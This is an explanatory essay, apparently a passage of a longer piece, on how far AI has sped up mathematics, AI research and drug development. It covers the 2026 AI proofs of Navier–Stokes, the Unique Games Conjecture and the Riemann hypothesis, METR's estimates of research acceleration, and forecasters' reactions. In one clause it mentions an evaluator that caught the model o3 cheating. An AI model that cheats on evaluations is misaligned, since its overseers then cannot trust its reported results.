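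Chips are harder to get around. A new chip factory takes years to build, so most of the chips available during a two-year takeoff would come from factories that existed when it began. Copies could use those chips more efficiently, or persuade their owner to move some from serving customers to running experiments, but neither would provide an unlimited supply.

### Mathematics, AI research and drug development

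The same million copies could therefore transform one field and barely speed up another.

| What the field needs | Mathematics | AI research | Drug development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments | Few, mostly quick calculations | Training runs lasting hours to months | Cell cultures for days or weeks, animal tests for months, human trials for years |
| Data | Mostly published already | Text, practice tasks and experimental results | Measurements from living things, often noisy |
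| Equipment | Ordinary computers | Very large numbers of chips | Laboratories, clinics and factories |
| Cooperation from other people | Almost none | Some, from chip suppliers and the company's managers | A great deal, from volunteers, doctors and regulators |
| Way of checking a result | A proof checker | Tests on new tasks, then a larger training run | A clinical trial |

Jones and Tonetti's formula gives a rough sense of how much these differences matter. At an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited thinking speeds up a field by a factor of 1/(1−s), where s is now the share of the work that consists of thinking. If that share were 99% in mathematics, 50% in AI research and 20% in drug development, the fields could go at most 100, 2 and 1.25 times as fast, respectively. These shares are only illustrative, and the elasticity probably differs between fields too. At an elasticity of 0.8, with the same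 shares, AI research could go 16 times as fast, but drug development only about 2.4 times as fast.

A shortage of other inputs should therefore hold copies back least in mathematics. Rapid progress there would be good evidence that artificial experts can achieve a great deal by thinking. It would be weaker evidence about AI research, where they would also have to share a limited supply of chips. Slow progress against Alzheimer's disease would be weak evidence that thinking achieves little, since even perfect researchers would have to wait for results from patients.

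## What happened when AI was put on problems people had left open?

In 2026 AI settled several of the most famous open problems in mathematics, the field where copies of an AI have the best chance of showing what thinking alone can achieve. For the three in the table, AI also wrote the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets software check that every step follows from earlier ones. The amount of AI work and human help varied greatly from problem to problem.

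| Problem | Who chose it | Work on it |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes | OpenAI staff, after hearing a rumour | About 10,000 agents, 88 hours |
| Unique Games Conjecture | OpenAI, as one of about 4,000 problems | For a typical result in the batch, one agent and about three hours' worth of computing |
| Riemann hypothesis | A mathematician at Anthropic | The mathematician and Claude, over several months |

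### Navier–Stokes in 88 hours

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. In 1934 Jean Leray proved that they always have solutions of a generalised kind, but nobody could say whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smooth must stay smooth, or whether its speed could grow without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for a proof of either answer.

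OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company found a solution. On 1 September its staff heard a rumour that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems. They set a new internal model to work on all the open ones, along with some easier questions. The agents worked in groups and could message each other within their group, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. For Navier–Stokes, OpenAI asked some groups to prove that flows stay smooth and others to prove that they can break down.

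One of the easier questions was about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, the internal friction that smooths a flow. Nearly 100 agents solved it in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes, showed them the Euler solution and passed the most useful ideas from each group to the others. On 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents had started, a group of about 10,000 found a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches while its speed grows without limit. The solution uses a smooth outside force on the fluid, which the official problem allows. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 more hours to write and check the Lean version.

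The agents produced about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes. At Aschenbrenner's rough rate of 100 tokens per minute of human thought, that equals about 10,800 years of full-time work by one person. A hundred specialists working on nothing else since 1934 would have done slightly less. The comparison is very loose, because an agent's token may be worth far less than an expert's. The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours* reports that the run probably cost millions of dollars.

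This result seems to show that sheer quantity of labour helps, which the objector doubts, but the model's ability may also explain it. OpenAI says the model was much more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and it did not compare the result with a run by fewer agents. We can't tell whether 500 copies of the same model would have needed a year or a week.

The agents also had a good starting point. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been making progress with a programme begun by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Hours before OpenAI's announcement, Buckmaster posted that he and Alpöge had shown that the Euler equations can break down when an outside force acts on the fluid. He alleged that OpenAI had heard about their progress and adopted their method. OpenAI denied this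 and said its agents had solved a different version of the Euler problem by different means. However, Scientific American reports that OpenAI's full Navier–Stokes solution used a method similar to Buckmaster and Alpöge's.

OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's unpublished work. It thinks it unlikely that anonymised data from their use of its products helped to improve its models, but it cannot rule this out. Either way, human mathematicians had already found a promising route, so the 88 hours cover only the last stage. Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger solution in November.

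### The Unique Games Conjecture

Subhash Khot proposed the Unique Games Conjecture in 2002. It is about puzzles made of many constraints, each linking two unknowns so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. In some puzzles nearly all the constraints can hold at once, and in others hardly any can. The conjecture is that telling these two kinds of puzzle apart is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

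The conjecture matters because many results follow from it. One example concerns the problem of dividing a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. A fast method from the 1990s always gets at least 87.8% of the maximum. If the conjecture is true, guaranteeing even slightly more is NP-hard.

OpenAI included a proof about Unique Games in a large release on 6 October. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted its results into 372 groups. If each group answers one problem, the model solved about one in eleven. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that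 the average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Unique Games is harder than the average problem in the release and may have taken much more.

Even so, this is a very different kind of success from Navier–Stokes. Where one agent solved a problem from one prompt, the number of copies contributed nothing. The agent did something human experts had not managed to do, which is evidence about the quality of AI but very little evidence about what a million copies no better than human experts would achieve.

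Human experts had already been working on the problem. Dor Minzer of MIT had helped prove a weaker version of it in 2018. According to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026), friends began texting him on 11 September that OpenAI was rumoured to have a proof and that he should publish anything he had. Three computer scientists then rushed to release a milestone result of their own.

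The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had also worked on the conjecture for years. Her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), quotes her reaction in *The Mathocalypse*. She found the paper so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help. She said it relies on a "completely new bizarre code", though she suspects a more natural proof may exist. The day after the release, Aaronson wrote that almost none of the proofs in the release had apparently been understood by any human yet.

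### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis about prime numbers in 1859. It implies a tight limit on the error of a formula that estimates how many primes there are below any given number. For example, there are about 38 billion primes below a trillion, and if the hypothesis is true, the formula's estimate is off by at most about 1.1 million.

Claude failed at this problem before it succeeded. In August an Anthropic employee asked an unreleased version to make a serious attempt. It didn't find a proof, but it improved a related result. The hypothesis says that every point in a certain infinite set lies on one line. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of the points do, and Claude raised that lower bound to 67.2%.

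Alpöge announced a full proof on 20 November. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of who did what. Alpöge had the idea of combining two methods that worked in a simplified setting, and he found the right setting for trying them on the real problem. From there, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". His favourite example involves the theta lift, a known construction in number theory. To study primes up to X, Claude suggested chaining together √X theta lifts, or a million for primes up to a trillion.

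Alpöge's timeline of the work begins on 6 October, when OpenAI announced a result related to one of the methods he used, and ends with the proof on 16 November. If he built on that result, a discovery by one company's AI helped another company's AI make a much bigger one within six weeks.

He released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, with no human-readable version. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The groups that maintain Lean and its mathematical library confirmed the proof the next day. They checked that the formal statement matches the Riemann hypothesis, that the code runs and proves that statement, and that it doesn't exploit a bug in Lean. They also ran it through several separate proof-checking programs, as Williams (2026) explains in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved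 math's most famous problem*.

Mathematicians will probably spend years working out why the proof works. The fact that AI found it matters more for the objection, because a company that wants to build better AI can use a method before anyone understands why it works.

### The HAWK signature scheme

AI has also found flaws that expert reviewers missed. HAWK, a scheme for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message, was a candidate for an American standard for signatures that quantum computers could not forge. Experts had reviewed it for two years. In July 2026 Anthropic reported, in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, that Claude Mythos Preview and one researcher had found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. The work took 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing at list prices. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day.

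Cryptographers measure a key's strength in bits, so halving that strength reduces an attacker's work by far more than half. Breaking a 128-bit key means trying 2¹²⁸ possibilities. At half the strength, the attacker has to try only 2⁶⁴, which is about 18 billion billion times fewer.

The contrast between 60 hours and two years is misleading, because no reviewer spent two years working only on HAWK. It was one of 40 schemes in the first round of the competition, and the reviewers had other jobs. For $100,000, an employer might have hired a good cryptographer to attack it for six months, and perhaps that would have worked too. Still, HAWK wasn't an obscure target, because cryptographers make their reputations by breaking schemes like it.

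The researchers also pushed the model to be ambitious. Willison (2026) quotes a prompt from Anthropic's cryptography work in which someone told it that "we are not looking for low hanging fruit". It was also a person who judged that the first findings weren't good enough.

### What had people been short of?

Mathematicians had strong reasons to solve the Riemann hypothesis and Navier–Stokes, so what they lacked was probably ability, knowledge, persistence or the right approach.

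For many smaller problems, mathematicians may have lacked only time. When a team tried Google DeepMind's search system AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, it slightly improved on the best known answer in 23 cases, matched it in 36 and fell short in the other eight. Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the mathematicians on the team, told Quanta Magazine that an expert might have got any one of these results in a few months. Patel recalls a similar reaction early in 2026 to the first of Paul Erdős's open questions that AI solved, which was that perhaps nobody had tried them or a similar solution was already in print. Erdős posed thousands of questions, far more than mathematicians have had time for.

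That explanation no longer held after May, when an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers says that no earlier AI proof had "come close" to its standard. In August OpenAI published ten more results on problems where, by its account, nobody had made progress on the main question for at least a decade. It spent less than $2,000 on each. Yuen (2026) writes in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that he spent a couple of years on one of the ten subjects as a graduate student, and that it led to some of his proudest work.

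Breadth of knowledge seems to have been a large part of the AI's advantage. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), the model that disproved Erdős's conjecture used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics, and human mathematicians improved its result within weeks once they had seen how it was done. Torres cites a number theorist's remark that the Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. Number theorists collectively knew all of that, but no one person did. This is a reason to doubt that a million human experts are a good guide to what a million copies of an AI could do, since the experts have to find out which of them knows a missing fact, while every copy has read nearly everything.

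Some fields had also expected the wrong answer. Multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n^ω steps for large n, and in the late 1960s Volker Strassen showed that ω is below 3. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls that colleagues were often extremely confident that the true value was 2. Researchers had lowered the upper bound to about 2.37. In October OpenAI published a method that achieves 9/4, or 2.25, using a completely different approach, and in November it proved that no lower exponent is possible.

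The belief may not have done much harm, since any improvement towards 2 was useful. The more harmful mistake was probably refining one family of methods for decades when a better one was available. Moshkovitz's colleagues were similarly divided, and many doubted that the Unique Games Conjecture was true. With Navier–Stokes, OpenAI assigned agents to both answers, so it did not have to guess.

All these successes come from a much larger number of attempts. About ten in eleven of the problems behind the October release apparently stayed open, and OpenAI's effort in September solved only one of the remaining prize problems. Willison pointed out that OpenAI did not say how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without success before publishing its ten proofs in August. A company that tries thousands of questions will find the ones that happen to suit its model, including some famous ones.

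Selection doesn't explain away the Riemann hypothesis, which was widely regarded as one of the hardest problems in mathematics. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says that for three decades people had named it in advance as the result that would signal dangerously advanced AI. Because of selection, the successes are a poor guide to how AI would do on a problem chosen at random, but they are not limited to easy problems.

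Some effort was also wasted. On 23 November Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the 1970s about which formulas a computer can evaluate efficiently. OpenAI released its own proof later the same day. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains that Anthropic's version gives the stronger bound, so OpenAI's mostly duplicated it. Rival companies evidently pick the same prominent problems, as rival scientists do. But when each attempt is this cheap and fast, the duplication hardly slows progress.

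### Can AI ask the questions?

People chose every one of these problems. In his August 2026 essay *Mathematics is Much More than Proof*, Ord argues that this is a serious limitation. Computers took over numerical calculation in the twentieth century and later much of algebra, and AI is now taking over proof. Mathematicians would still have to decide what is worth proving and, more rarely, invent whole new fields.

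Ord argues that there are too many possible questions to search blindly. More mathematical statements would fit on one line of a journal page than there are particles in the observable universe. Even a machine that could prove any true statement in a microsecond would not reach Erdős's question about unit distances before the stars burned out if it worked through statements blindly. Good mathematicians somehow go almost straight to the important questions. Ord sees very little evidence either way about whether AI can do this. There is no good test of the skill, so developers have no obvious way to train it.

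Ord also tries to measure how much of the work lies in the question. A yes-or-no question already contains all the information in the eventual theorem except one bit, the answer. This shows that a well-chosen question is valuable, but bits are a poor measure of effort, since settling the Riemann hypothesis would count as only one bit despite 167 years of work on it.

Ord's point about new fields is more troubling for anyone who expects a lot from intelligence alone. In the nineteenth century, mathematicians began to study curved spaces and spaces of more than three dimensions. Ord thinks someone could have explained the main ideas to Euclid in an afternoon by drawing in the sand, yet nobody thought of them for another two thousand years. If he is right, many very clever people missed ideas that needed no new tools, and AI copies could miss such ideas for just as long. But there may be many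 more ideas like these still to find, and copies that learned to look for them could make very rapid progress.

Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem without being able to ask deep questions, which shows how much can be achieved by answering them. This is a good reply about fast takeoff, because AI companies mainly want to know whether a method works. It is weaker if making AI much better requires a new idea of the kind Ord describes, because nobody would know which question to give the AI copies.

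The results since August have narrowed the gap a little. Ord mentions in a footnote that finding powerful new methods is another important kind of mathematical work. The strange code in the Unique Games proof and the enormous chains in the Riemann proof look like new methods, so AI can evidently be inventive when pursuing a goal. These results provide no evidence about its ability to choose the goal, which is a different skill.

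### How much faster is AI research?

The best evidence about AI research comes from METR, the evaluator that caught o3 cheating. Its staff spent three months inside Anthropic, and in November 2026 they concluded that the company was making progress on well-defined tasks twice as fast as a year earlier. Patel quotes METR as attributing the "majority of this acceleration" to Anthropic's use of AI. If that means more than half of the doubling, AI alone sped up progress by a factor of between 1.4 and two. The rest presumably came from things like extra staff and chips.

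This is a large effect for one year, but it applies to well-defined tasks. Research also includes deciding what to try, and METR's figure may overstate how much faster the whole process has become.

The companies' own figures show how quickly they are handing work to AI. Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" more than 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, the 10% of researchers who used AI most went from using about $1,000 of it a day at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 by the end of August. Spending measures only how much AI people use, and they could be wasting some of it.

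OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) has a more useful measure, the share of tasks that agents finished without help. The company estimates that agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Researchers chose which tasks to hand over, and they probably chose ones that suited the agents. They may also have handed over harder tasks as the agents improved, in which case the true improvement was larger than the figures suggest.

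To estimate roughly how much such percentages could increase output, suppose agents do a fraction *a* of all the work, instantly and with no need for checking. People then do only the remaining 1 − *a*, so they can get through 1/(1 − *a*) times as much work in the same time.

| Share of work that agents do | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| 23% | 1.3 |
| 46% | 1.9 |
| 90% | 10 |
| 99% | 100 |

The real gain at 46% must be smaller than 1.9, because checking takes time and many tasks are longer than four hours. That is consistent with METR's estimate for Anthropic. The table also shows why we can't predict much about future gains from today's modest ones. Going from nothing to 46% less than doubles the pace, while going from 90% to 99% multiplies it by ten. If AI takes over the last tasks quickly, most of the acceleration will come suddenly at the end. But if it takes ten years to automate a few of them,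 most of the acceleration won't come until then.

For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), staff at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave six recent models tasks from their own jobs and graded the results by hand. None of the models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% of that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are about equal on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. The models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. However, two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

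The weaknesses Epoch's staff describe are close to the ones Ord worries about, though the staff may have unusual tastes, and a model that reaches 82% of their standard could still save them a lot of time. Oddly, companies whose AI can prove the Riemann hypothesis can't yet sell a model that writes a research report as well as an ordinary employee of a small institute. The most likely explanation is that a computer can check a proof, so developers can train on millions of attempts, while only an experienced person can tell whether a report has missed the point.

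This complicates using 2026 as a test of the objection, which is about copies that match human experts at everything AI research requires. Current models are far better than experts at some of that work and worse than competent staff at other parts. A twofold speed-up from these models is compatible with a much larger one from models without the weak spots.

### Biology and medicine

Biology has had one comparable success. By 2022, laboratories had spent about 50 years working out the shapes of proteins one at a time, and the public database that Hill and Stein studied held roughly 190,000 of them. That year Google DeepMind published predicted shapes for more than 200 million proteins, produced by AlphaFold, an AI system it had trained on the database. Some of the predictions are unreliable, but biologists now consult them routinely.

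Unlike most problems in biology, this one had decades of data to learn from, and researchers could score a prediction by comparing it with an experiment. People had produced that data, so it would be wrong to conclude that AI did in two years what people failed to do in 50.

Drugs designed with AI still have to go through years of trials. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose a target for treating a disease that scars the lungs and to design a drug against that target, rentosertib. It had a candidate drug by early 2021, after about 18 months. In 2025 it published its first trial of whether the drug helps patients. Patients on the highest dose did better than those on a placebo, but the trial had only 71 people and lasted 12 weeks, so larger trials have to follow. Designing the drug faster would have shortened patients' wait by no more than about 18 months.

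### What forecasters made of it

The mathematical results changed Patel's mind about AI in general. Earlier in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November he wrote that AI could match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expects it to match the best experts in every field by 2030, possibly as early as 2027. He argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics that AI has been best at.

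Other well-informed people expect it to take longer. In a debate that Patel published later that month, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for the full automation of work was 2040. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and his colleagues, had described such an explosion in 2027. The disagreement is large, but someone convinced by the "millions of geniuses" objection would have to put the chance of an explosion within about two years much lower than 20%.

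Forecasters have mostly been too cautious about this kind of AI progress so far. Mowshowitz notes that in July, forecasters on Metaculus expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the 2040s, and just before Alpöge's announcement they expected one around 2035. Many users don't keep their forecasts up to date, so their real expectations were probably somewhat earlier. Claude put the chance of a proof within a 40-day window at 0.05%.

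Some people may have since overcorrected. Within a week, a prediction market's implied chance that someone would settle P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50%. P versus NP is the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Even Mowshowitz, who expects rapid progress, calls the jump an overreaction.

Someone whose forecast for the Riemann hypothesis was nine years too late has good reason to expect other problems with checkable answers to be solved sooner than they had thought. They have less reason to change their forecast for the work in Epoch's test, where the models had trouble recognising what mattered.
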